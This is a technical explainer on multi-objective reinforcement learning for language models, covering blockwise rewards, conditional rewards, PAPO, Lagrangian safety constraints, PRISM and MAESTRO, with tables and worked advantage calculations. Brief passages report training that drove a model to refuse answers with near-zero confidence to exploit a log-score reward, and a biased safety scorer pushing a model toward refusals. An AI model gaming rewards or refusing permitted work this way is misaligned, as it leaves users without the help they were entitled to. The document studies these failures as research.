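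They compared the method with RLCR, which gives the whole response a single reward of $c-(q-c)^2$. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, then calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model | RLCR | Blockwise, mean of the whole group | Blockwise, correct and wrong separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7% / 0.059 | 66.4% / 0.069 | 67.9% / 0.030 |
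| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 75.0% / 0.043 | 72.7% / 0.020 | 75.1% / 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.6% / 0.031 | 76.6% / 0.032 | 77.3% / 0.040 |

Blockwise training roughly matched RLCR, so a well-designed single reward can do as well. The benefit is that the developer has less to design. When Pavlenko and colleagues replaced the squared error with a logarithmic score and added it to correctness, GRPO taught the model to refuse to answer and report a confidence near zero. The arithmetic explains why. A refusal earns about 0, while an honest attempt with a success rate of $p$ earns on average

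$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative unless $p$ exceeds about 0.65. With RLCR's squared error the average is $p^2$, so trying always pays. Under blockwise training the confidence reward never reaches the solution's tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter base model reached 76.7% with the logarithmic score, though it needed twice as many training steps.

Dividing a response this way requires that its parts have clear boundaries and that each reward depend mainly on the tokens of one part. A solution followed by a confidence report meets both conditions, as does a first attempt followed by a revision, which Pavlenko and colleagues also tried. The answers about the drain do not, because the instructions that make answer A dangerous are among those that make it helpful.

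## PAPO, conditional rewards and constraints, which put one objective first

A developer may refuse to trade one objective for another. For example, helpful detail doesn't make up for advice that would produce toxic gas in a kitchen, and brevity doesn't make up for a wrong answer to a maths problem. Safety and correctness are then primary objectives, which take priority, while helpfulness and brevity are auxiliary objectives, which may only refine the choice of response. GD²PO, which drops responses with conflicting rewards, gives the rewards equal priority, but three other approaches rank them. A conditional reward counts the auxiliary objective only when a response meets the primary one. PAPO (primary advantage policy optimisation, October 2026) limits how far the auxiliary objective can change each advantage. A constraint sets a required level for the primary objective, and training raises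 the weight on that objective until the policy reaches the level.

### Why a small weight is not enough

A developer could instead give the auxiliary objective a very small weight. If correctness and brevity each score 0 or 1, any weight below 1 on brevity gives every correct response a higher total than every wrong one. Wider scales need more extreme weights. If helpfulness is scored from 0 to 10, only a safety weight above 10 guarantees that every safe answer outscores every unsafe one. If helpfulness is scored by a reward model with no upper limit, no safety weight is large enough.

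Normalisation can also cancel the weight given to brevity. When four responses to a problem are all correct, or all wrong, their total rewards differ only in brevity, so the spread of those totals is proportional to brevity's weight. GRPO divides by that spread, which gives a single overlong response among the four an advantage of −1.73 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. GDPO's weights don't cancel, but it still magnifies a violation that is rare within its group.

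In tests on DeepSeek-R1-7B, Liu and colleagues, the NVIDIA team behind GDPO, kept the reward weight for correctness at 1 and lowered the weight for staying within 4,000 tokens. They then repeated the runs with a conditional length reward, which only correct responses could earn. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, then the share of responses over the limit, both in per cent.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
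|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Halving the weight on the ordinary length reward changed the share of overlong responses by only 0.2 points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the policy learning the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. None of the runs with an ordinary length reward kept the model's original accuracy of 55.4%.

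### Conditional rewards

For a primary reward $r_p$, an auxiliary reward $r_a$ and a threshold $t$, the conditional reward is

$$\tilde r_a = \begin{cases} r_a & \text{if } r_p \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the maths experiment, a short correct response earns a total reward of 2, a long correct one earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. The policy can no longer get the length reward for short wrong answers, and its correctness fell only slightly at the start of training. With equal reward weights, GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME with 12.3% of responses over the length limit, while GRPO scored 53.3% with 29.2% over the limit.

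Part of the gain comes from a looser limit on length. Averaged over five benchmarks, the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 4.9%. An ordinary length reward with a weight of 0.25 gave 69.3% accuracy and 1.6% overlong responses. Comparing GRPO and GDPO is more informative when their response lengths are similar. With the conditional reward, GRPO at a weight of 1 averaged 68.3% accuracy with 10.7% of responses over the limit, and GDPO at a weight of 0.5 averaged 70.8% with 12.3% over the limit.

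In the four-answer example, helpfulness counts only if the answer is safe. The totals become 0, 7, 5 and 3, with a mean of 3.75 and a standard deviation of 2.59. GRPO's advantages are therefore −1.45 for A, +1.26 for B, +0.48 for C and −0.29 for D. The toxic-gas answer, A, now comes last even though the weights haven't changed.

The rule ignores differences among responses that fail the condition. An unsafe answer with careful instructions and an unsafe answer full of nonsense both score 0, and a group in which every response fails provides no signal. Requiring several conditions can make the reward too rare to learn from. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path, with a score that drops to zero if the car fails any of four safety checks. When they used that score as the reward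 for GRPO, it fell from 0.651 to 0.612. Conditions do not always cause this problem. The baseline that beat GDPO in *What Broke & Why* also made its other rewards depend on correctness.

A conditional reward can also punish a correct response. If all eight responses to a problem are correct and one is too long, GRPO gives the long one −2.65, just as it would a lone failure. *SmartThinker* (2026) avoids this by choosing the length weight $\lambda$ separately for each group. Its length reward is zero or negative for correct responses and zero for wrong ones, and the weight must satisfy

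$$\lambda \le \frac{p_{\text{err}}}{\mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{len}}) - \min(r_{\text{len}})},$$

where $p_{\text{err}}$ is the share of wrong responses. Suppose three of four responses are correct, and one of those three has a length reward of −1 while all the others have 0. The limit is then $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. At that weight the long correct response scores $2/3$, exactly the group's mean, so its advantage is zero. If no response is wrong, the limit is zero, which leaves no room for a length reward on problems the policy always solves, although shortening is safest there.

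A condition can apply to the whole training run instead of to individual responses. *AALC* (2025) phases in the length reward as accuracy on a validation set approaches a target.

### How PAPO combines two advantages

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, wanted to keep the distinctions that a conditional reward ignores. Their method, PAPO, normalises the two rewards separately, which gives each response a primary advantage $A_p$ and an auxiliary advantage $A_a$. If $A_a$ is multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ and added to $A_p$, the sum takes the sign of $A_a$ when the two have opposite signs and $\alpha|A_a|$ exceeds $|A_p|$. Yuan and colleagues call this advantage priority inversion. Under GDPO, it affects answer D, which is safe and has a safety advantage of +0.58, but whose low helpfulness brings the sum down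 to −0.76, below that of the toxic-gas answer.

PAPO adds the two advantages when they agree and shrinks the primary one when they don't:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_p + \alpha A_a & \text{if } A_p A_a \ge 0 \\[4pt] A_p\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha |A_a|}{|A_p| + \varepsilon}\right)\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\tanh$ starts at 0, rises almost in a straight line for small inputs, and levels off just below 1. The result is therefore close to ordinary addition when the conflict is weak, and the advantage shrinks towards zero when the conflict is strong.

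The combined advantage keeps the sign of the primary advantage $A_p$. If the advantages agree, adding a number of the same sign, or zero, cannot change the sign of $A_p$. If they conflict, the input to $\tanh$ is positive, so $\tanh$ lies between 0 and 1 and the bracket is a positive number below 1, which means multiplying $A_p$ by it does not change the sign. Any response with a positive primary advantage therefore gets a higher combined advantage than any response with a negative one.

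The trainer then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation again. This cannot change the order of the answers, but it can change the sign of an answer's value. The table shows the four-answer example with safety as the primary objective, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

| Answer | Safety, normalised | Helpfulness, normalised | Plain sum | PAPO, combined | PAPO, after centring and division |
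|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.73 | +1.34 | −0.39 | −0.61 | −1.31 |
| B | +0.58 | +0.45 | +1.02 | +1.02 | +1.49 |
| C | +0.58 | −0.45 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| D | +0.58 | −1.34 | −0.76 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

The combined advantages average +0.16. Subtracting this average moves D from +0.01 to −0.15 and A from −0.61 to −0.76, so training discourages the unhelpful answer, but less than the unsafe one. Dividing by 0.58 then increases all four advantages in magnitude.

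Yuan and colleagues argue that such a change of sign does not count as priority inversion, because it comes from moving the common reference point. But the normalised primary advantages average zero by construction, so the reference point moves only because of the auxiliary reward. The shift can also favour a failure. The table returns to the easy question on which separate normalisation favoured a brief wrong solution over two correct ones:

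| Solution | GRPO on the sum | Separate normalisation | PAPO | Conditional reward with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (two of these) | +0.58 | +0.42 | +0.77 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, brief | +0.58 | +0.73 | +0.13 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, long | −1.73 | −1.58 | −1.67 | −1.00 |

PAPO ranks the brief wrong solution below the correct ones, as intended, but still reinforces it. For safety, the sign of the advantage matters more than the ranking, because a positive advantage makes an unsafe answer more likely.

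The primary objective also has no influence when every response does equally well on it. $A_p$ is then zero for the whole group, so PAPO's combined advantage is $\alpha A_a$, and the final division cancels $\alpha$. On a problem the policy always gets wrong, PAPO rewards short wrong solutions at full strength, whereas a conditional reward gives no signal.

### The version for PPO

With a critic, each token has its own advantage, so two objectives may agree at one point in a response and conflict at another. PAPO's version for PPO gives the critic two output heads, one to predict the primary reward and the other the auxiliary reward. The trainer computes generalised advantage estimates from each head, combines them token by token with the same formula, and normalises the results over the mini-batch. Suppose a line of algebra has an advantage of −0.3 for correctness and +0.1 for brevity. PAPO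 gives −0.20, the same as addition to two decimal places. If the advantage for brevity were +0.6, addition would give +0.3, but PAPO would give −0.01.

Each head learns from its own reward, not the combined advantage. Many pairs of advantages produce the same combined value, so training a critic on that value would lose the information about which objective produced it.

### PAPO's results

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 competition problems, with correctness as the primary reward and staying within 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. They also trained it on tasks in which calling a tool is sometimes unnecessary. There, correctness was again the primary reward, and making fewer calls was the auxiliary one. The maths columns are averages over six benchmarks.

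| Method | Maths accuracy (%) | Within the length limit (%) | Tool-task accuracy (%) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4 | 56.7 | 84.2 | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 51.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 0.25 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 0.33 |
| PPO | 43.6 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 0.37 |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6 | 80.3 | 88.9 | 0.56 |

PAPO was the only method that raised maths accuracy above its starting point. The size of its lead is less certain, because these results use a single response per problem and the average gives a competition with 30 problems as much weight as a benchmark with 500. Counting every problem equally reduces PAPO's lead over PPO from 13.0 points to 6.6. Of that 6.6, the second critic head alone added 1.2 points and the formula added the other 5.4.

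A second test, which sampled several responses per problem, confirmed the accuracy gain but not the gain in brevity. PAPO with GRPO averaged 60.0% accuracy, against 52.5% for GRPO and 52.3% for GDPO, but only 89.9% of its responses stayed within the length limit, compared with 96.9% for GRPO and 97.7% for GDPO. PAPO therefore seems to gain some of its accuracy by allowing longer responses, which is reasonable if correctness has priority. Yuan and colleagues describe GDPO as a conditional method, but they gave it an ordinary length reward, so the experiments don't show whether PAPO is better than a conditional reward.

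On tool tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 76.0% accuracy with GRPO and 81.1% with PAPO, while its tool calls per task rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The largest gain was on hard tasks, which more often require a tool. On those tasks, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.6% and calls per task from 0.65 to 0.87.

To test PAPO on safety, Yuan and colleagues started from *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method that trains models on text and images under a safety constraint. They replaced its rule for combining rewards with PAPO's and made safety the primary objective. Safety improved on two 7-billion-parameter models, and helpfulness stayed competitive. These runs used PPO with a critic, so they provide little evidence of how PAPO would affect safety with GRPO.

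### Constraints and the Lagrange multiplier

A constraint lets a developer state a required level instead of a weight. Let $J_R$ be the average of the reward to maximise, and let $J_C$ be the average of a cost, such as 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The aim is to make $J_R$ as large as possible while keeping $J_C$ at or below a threshold $d$. The usual method adds a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and solves

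$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big).$$

The trainer alternates between two steps. It updates the policy with the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, then updates the multiplier with a small learning rate $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

If the threshold is 1% and the policy gives unsafe answers 8% of the time, $\lambda$ rises by $0.07\eta$ and the next step penalises unsafe answers more heavily. Once the rate falls below 1%, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness gets more relative weight in training. Safety has priority because it is the constraint, even though the formula maximises helpfulness.

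Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to language models, using PPO and a critic. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful. Ideally, no response to any prompt would score above zero, but they considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead. Their multiplier rule works on logarithms, which keeps $\lambda$ positive:

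$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,\bar C$$

Here $\bar C$ is a moving average of the harm score, measured from the threshold. Over three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that human raters considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier accounts for only part of this drop, because each round also used new human judgements and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

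Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Even the best weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's comparisons. But as with other changing weights, if $\lambda$ settles, the final policy is also optimal for a fixed weighted sum. The multiplier's advantage is that it sets the weight automatically and can change it during training.

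### What normalisation does to the multiplier

Several researchers have since replaced PPO with GRPO or its variants. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of an unsafe answer has the same effect on the advantages as giving safety a weight of $\lambda$, so GRPO again limits how low the toxic-gas answer's advantage can go. If the four answers were equally helpful, the multiplier would cancel out, and that advantage would be −1.73 at any positive $\lambda$. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which adds a safety constraint to GRPO for models that process images and text, identifies this cancellation as one of two reasons why simply combining GRPO with a multiplier fails.

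Girgis and colleagues analyse the case with several constraints. As with fixed weights, each multiplier's effect under GRPO depends on the spread of its cost in the group and on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the combined reward. Raising one multiplier changes $\sigma$, which changes the influence of the reward and every other constraint. Within one group, the change in $\sigma$ only rescales the whole update, but $\sigma$ differs between groups, so the direction of the average update also changes. They therefore normalise the reward and each cost separately, as GDPO does with rewards, before applying the multipliers. The reward's own weight is 1 minus the sum of the multipliers. They acknowledge that this method no longer solves the original problem exactly, but the multipliers can partly correct for this because they respond to measured violation rates.

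In a small test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava and a flat battery, with a threshold of 1% for each. Adding the rewards before normalising them drove both violation rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. This was probably because only the penalties varied in groups where no attempt reached the goal, so normalising gave them full weight. Normalising each reward before adding them kept the rates nearer their thresholds and made training more stable across five seeds.

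Girgis and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K word problems. They constrained correctness and two format checks, and maximised brevity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the average length in tokens.

| Model size | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, rewards added first | Constrained GRPO, normalised first | Constrained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9 / 297 | 64.0 / 247 | 71.2 / 293 | 60.4 / 347 |
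| 3 billion | 77.0 / 330 | 75.1 / 335 | 80.2 / 350 | 64.2 / 753 |
| 7 billion | 76.8 / 127 | 73.1 / 120 | 88.7 / 257 | 89.1 / 328 |

The comparison is clearest for the smallest model, where normalising first beat GDPO by 8.3 points with responses of almost the same length. At 7 billion parameters, normalising first produced responses twice as long as GDPO's, and GDPO with a larger weight on correctness might have closed some of the gap.

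In the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues required the car to pass each of three checks in 99% of scenes. Normalising the rewards before adding them improved safety substantially but missed all three thresholds, reaching 95.7% for avoiding collisions, 92.8% for staying on the drivable area and 98.9% for driving in the right direction. The overall score was 0.774, compared with 0.743 when they added the rewards first and 0.651 before reinforcement learning. Constrained PPO scored slightly higher than constrained GRPO on a harder set of synthetic scenes, at 0.536 against 0.516.

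Constraints on length are also common. *Leash* (2025), which builds on DAPO, and *LACONIC* (2026) both maximise task reward while limiting the average number of tokens. LACONIC deliberately sets no limit on individual responses, so that hard problems can use tokens saved on easy ones. With an average limit of 4,000 tokens, half the responses could use 1,000 each and the other half 7,000. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the priority by shortening responses as far as possible while keeping performance above a threshold.

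### What each approach guarantees

Conditional rewards and PAPO both guarantee how some responses rank by advantage within a single update. If the primary reward is 0 or 1 and the auxiliary reward is never negative, a conditional reward gives every response that passes a higher advantage than every response in its group that fails. A large length penalty would break this guarantee, because a long correct response could then score below a wrong one. PAPO guarantees the same order for any auxiliary reward, as long as the primary reward is 0 or 1. If the primary reward has many levels, PAPO guarantees only that responses above the group's average get higher advantages than those below it, and the auxiliary reward may reorder responses within either set.

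Neither guarantee applies to the trained policy. Updates for different prompts change the same parameters, so training the model to answer easy problems briefly can still reduce its accuracy on hard ones.

A constraint applies to the policy's average over prompts, and it holds only if training converges and the level is achievable. It doesn't guarantee anything about a single update, so while $\lambda$ is small, the toxic-gas answer can still get the strongest reinforcement. A policy can also meet a 1% limit while giving an unsafe answer to the same rare question every time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. A small fixed weight on the auxiliary objective generally doesn't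 guarantee that one objective comes first in each update or that the average meets a set level.

### When the primary scorer is wrong

Putting one objective first makes the primary scorer's mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the safety scorer wrongly flags B, the most helpful safe answer. GRPO on the unweighted sum would still give B an advantage of +0.28, because its helpfulness partly offsets the error, but it would also give the unsafe A +1.39. The conditional reward gives A and B −0.94 each. PAPO gives B −1.38 and A −0.30, because A's greater helpfulness cancels more of its penalty. PAPO also reinforces D, which is unhelpful. If the scorer instead fails to flag A, all four answers look equally safe and differ only in helpfulness, so both the conditional reward and PAPO give A +1.34, the largest advantage in the group.

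A constraint averages over many responses, so occasional mistakes in both directions may cancel, but a consistent bias does not. If the limit is 5% and 8% of answers are harmful, a scorer that detects only half of them gives a measured rate of 4%, and the multiplier falls when it should rise. If a scorer wrongly flags 6% of harmless answers, the measured rate may never fall to 5%. The multiplier then keeps rising, which pushes the model towards whatever the scorer flags least, perhaps refusals. Even Dai and colleagues' purpose-built harm model classified 95.6% of responses correctly in the first round but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two.

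*Safety as a Budget* corrects the bias by labelling a few hundred training responses and fitting an increasing function from the scorer's scores to the labelled rate of harm. The trainer uses the corrected values in the penalty and to update the multiplier, and keeps the multiplier in the advantage so that normalisation cannot cancel it. The share of harmful responses fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%, and it fell for every random seed. The same language model labelled the responses for the correction and for the final test, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both.

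## PRISM and other methods that leave the trade-off to the user

A policy trained on a single combined advantage gives every user the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that if 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on their averaged preferences favours directness and serves the minority badly. A developer could train a separate policy for every weighting, but that takes a lot of compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 102 GPU hours to do this for eleven weightings of two rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model. PRISM (July 2026) instead trains one policy per reward inside a shared network and combines their predictions with weights that the user can change later. Another method, preference-conditioned training, puts the weights in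 the prompt.

### Averaging parameters and adding logits

An early way to postpone the choice was to average models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model on each reward, all from the same starting point, and averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

The user picks the $\lambda_k$ after training. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually gives a useless network, but it works if fine-tuning has left both close to the model they started from. Rame and colleagues hypothesised that, on every reward, the averaged model would score at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores, and that varying $\lambda$ would trace the Pareto front.

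They tested this with LLaMA-7B, PPO and two rewards for summaries, completeness and factual accuracy. Averaging the models from two training runs did about as well as separate runs at many weightings. On news articles, the area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the separate runs. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the averaged models and 1.186 for the separate runs.

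Averaging models' parameters is not guaranteed to find the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for training with a KL penalty, and combines the models' predictions instead. At each step, every model gives each candidate token a logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The method adds the models' logits using the user's weights and picks the token with the highest total. With three equally weighted objectives, it earned 12.8% more reward than parameter averaging, though it did worse than separate training at balancing harmlessness and humour. It also has to run a whole model for each objective.

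### PRISM's derivation

PRISM uses the same addition but replaces the separate models with branches of one network, and subtracts a branch trained on failures. The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective. For one reward $R$ and a reference policy $\mu$, the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,y)}$$

Here $\eta$ is 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty. For $N$ rewards, Liang and colleagues maximise

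$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\,\psi\Big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

where $\psi$ is a penalty that is large whenever any one reward is low. The best policy is then

$$\pi^* \propto \mu\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \eta\gamma\psi\Big).$$

Since the $\alpha_k$ minus $\gamma$ equal 1, $\mu$ can be split into one power for each term:

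$$\pi^* \propto \frac{\prod_k \big(\mu\,e^{\eta R_k}\big)^{\alpha_k}}{\big(\mu\,e^{\eta\psi}\big)^{\gamma}} \propto \frac{\prod_k (\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^{\gamma}}$$

Each bracket is the best policy for a single objective. The positive policy $\pi_k^+$ maximises reward $k$, and the negative policy $\pi^-$ maximises the failure penalty. None of them depends on the weights, so the trainer can learn them first and leave the weights until later. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which PRISM applies to the logits $\ell_t$ at each token:

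$$\ell_t = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\ell_{k,t}^+ - \gamma\,\ell_t^-$$

$\pi^*$ is exactly the policy that training on a weighted sum, plus the penalty, would ideally reach, even though the paper's title advises developers not to mix rewards. In the four-answer example, if the reference policy writes all four answers equally often and $\gamma$ is zero, the combined policy writes the toxic-gas answer, A, more often than B until safety has more than twice the weight of helpfulness. A plain weighted sum has the same threshold. Any advantage over a weighted sum must come from easier training or from being able to change the weights later.

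### How PRISM trains the branches

All $N+1$ policies share one network. A short learned prefix, placed after the prompt, tells the network which policy to act as. The combined policy writes a group of responses, and the trainer normalises each reward within the group to get $z_{k,i}$, as GDPO does. Response $i$ then has a separate advantage in each branch:

$$A^{+}_{k,i} = \sigma(z_{k,i}) - c, \qquad A^{-}_i = c - \Big(\prod_k \sigma(z_{k,i})\Big)^{1/N}$$

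Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 0.5$, the four answers get these advantages:

| Answer | Helpfulness branch | Safety branch | Negative branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.29 | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| B | +0.11 | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| C | −0.11 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.29 | +0.14 | +0.14 |

The negative branch learns to write A, which is unsafe, and D, which is unhelpful. Subtracting its logits makes both less likely. Training the negative branch changes only its own prefix, so the shared network does not learn to produce failures. Training the positive branches changes both their prefixes and the shared network.

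This differs from the derivation in several ways. The branches are not the exact optimal policies, because GRPO takes a limited number of clipped steps on squeezed, normalised advantages. As in GDPO, normalising also keeps the weights $\alpha_k$ from setting a fixed exchange rate between the rewards. Since every positive branch updates the same network, rewards can still pull its parameters in opposite directions.

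Adding logits also departs from the formula for $\pi^*$ because it works token by token. The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, while adding logits multiplies next-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to one at every step. The rescaling factor depends on the text so far, so it does not cancel when two responses are compared.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how large this gap can be in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for people who are both. Token-level multiplication gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with words that fit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". Across 200 continuations, scores from whole-response multiplication had a correlation of 0.958 with scores from a prompt asking for a physicist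 and author, compared with 0.090 for token-level multiplication. PRISM's gap may be smaller, because its branches answer the same prompt and train on text that the combined policy wrote.

### PRISM's results

In their science experiment, Liang and colleagues rewarded three small models for correct answers and for using the required format. They tested the models on ScienceQA, a set of school-level questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. The overall score is the average of the percentages of responses with the correct format, with the correct answer, and with both. The table compares PRISM with the best other method for each model, which was GDPO for the first two and GRPO on summed rewards for the third.

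| Model | PRISM, overall | Lead, overall | Lead in format | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 62.7 | 17.8 | 34.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 71.3 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 69.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

An arithmetic error appears to inflate the 8.0-point lead. PRISM's three GPQA percentages for that model average 47.6, but Liang and colleagues report 58.5. Correcting this reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

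Most of PRISM's lead is in format, which explains why it nearly disappears on the 3-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B never used the required format before training, and on GPQA it used it only 26% of the time after training with GDPO, against 81% with PRISM. The 3-billion-parameter model already used the format almost half the time, and summed GRPO raised that to 99.8% on ScienceQA and 88% on GPQA, so PRISM had little left to improve. PRISM's two-point lead in GPQA accuracy on this model amounts to nine questions, and every method left the model less accurate on GPQA than before training.

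PRISM's lead on the smallest model may partly reflect faster learning. In a tool-calling run with three rewards, PRISM came close to its best scores after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000, though each PRISM step has more branches to update. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap.

On tool calling with the 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM raised correct formatting from GDPO's 93.8% to 95.2% and accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard's own measure from 52.1% to 53.5%. Accuracy on a stricter measure was almost unchanged, at 36.2% against GDPO's 36.4%. In one category, function calls collected from real users, PRISM scored 62.2%, below the 68.0% that GRPO scored with summed rewards.

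PRISM's average score for helpfulness and safety was higher than the best baseline's on all three datasets, by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04 points, and it improved both objectives each time. These differences are also small, the evaluation used the same kind of reward-model scores as training, and Liang and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs.

Removing parts of PRISM lowered leaderboard accuracy slightly, from 53.5% to 52.6% with a single positive branch for all rewards and to 52.8% without the negative branch. Accuracy fell to 52.5% when the branches generated their training responses separately, which supports training on text that the combined policy generates.

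### What the adjustable weights do, and what they cost

To test the weights, Liang and colleagues gave one of three rewards (correctness, format or length of reasoning) a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 each, with $\gamma$ at 0.05. Each reward's measure was highest when that reward had the largest weight. A drawback is that favoring format or length can lead the model to take the wrong action. When a user asked for two cinema tickets, the model called the ticket-buying tool if correctness had the largest weight, but looked up show times if format or length did. Users may differ over how much reasoning they want to read, but hardly anyone would give up the right tool call for better format or length.

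At each step, PRISM runs $N+1$ branches together as a batch, adds their logits, draws one token and appends it to the text in every branch. On eight H800 GPUs, a response took 2.01 seconds with an ordinary policy, 2.04 with two rewards and 2.12 with three. Although the added delay is small, computation and the memory for the branches' text grow in proportion to $N+1$, so a server with no spare capacity would probably handle far fewer users. Liang and colleagues tested at most three rewards.

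### Putting the weights in the prompt

A preference-conditioned policy needs only one branch because it takes the weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO (October 2026), begins each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training, it draws a set of weights $w$ for each prompt and rewards the response with $\sum_k w_k r_k$, so the policy learns to answer the same question differently under different weights.

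The developer must decide how often each set of weights appears in training. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed choice suited every pair of objectives. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness the policy then gave nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights. Drawing mostly extreme weights fixed this. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training, towards weights under which the policy earns little:

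$$\max_\theta\; \min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(a)}\Big[\sum_k w_k J_k(\theta, w)\Big]$$

Here $J_k(\theta, w)$ is the average of reward $k$ when the prompt contains $w$. The Dirichlet distribution, $\mathrm{Dir}(a)$, produces sets of weights that add up to 1, and its positive parameters $a_k$ determine which sets are common. Each training round has two parts:

1. The policy answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The trainer estimates $g_k$, the effect of raising $a_k$ on the weighted score, and replaces $a_k$ with $a_k e^{-\nu g_k}$, where $\nu$ is a learning rate.
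2. The policy answers 64 more prompts with weights from the new distribution, and the trainer updates it with PPO.

For the first part, the trainer replaces raw rewards with a smoothed rank within the batch, so that rewards with larger numbers do not control the distribution. This makes the update a heuristic rather than an exact step on the formula above. MAESTRO also uses a critic, with a separate output for each objective. A GRPO version would need the same weights in every prompt of a group, or it would compare answers to different requests.

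If two objectives conflict, even the best possible policy scores lower at a balanced weighting than at either extreme, so a low score does not always mean that the policy needs more training under those weights. A better target would be the gap between the policy's score and the best achievable score, but measuring that would require the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid.

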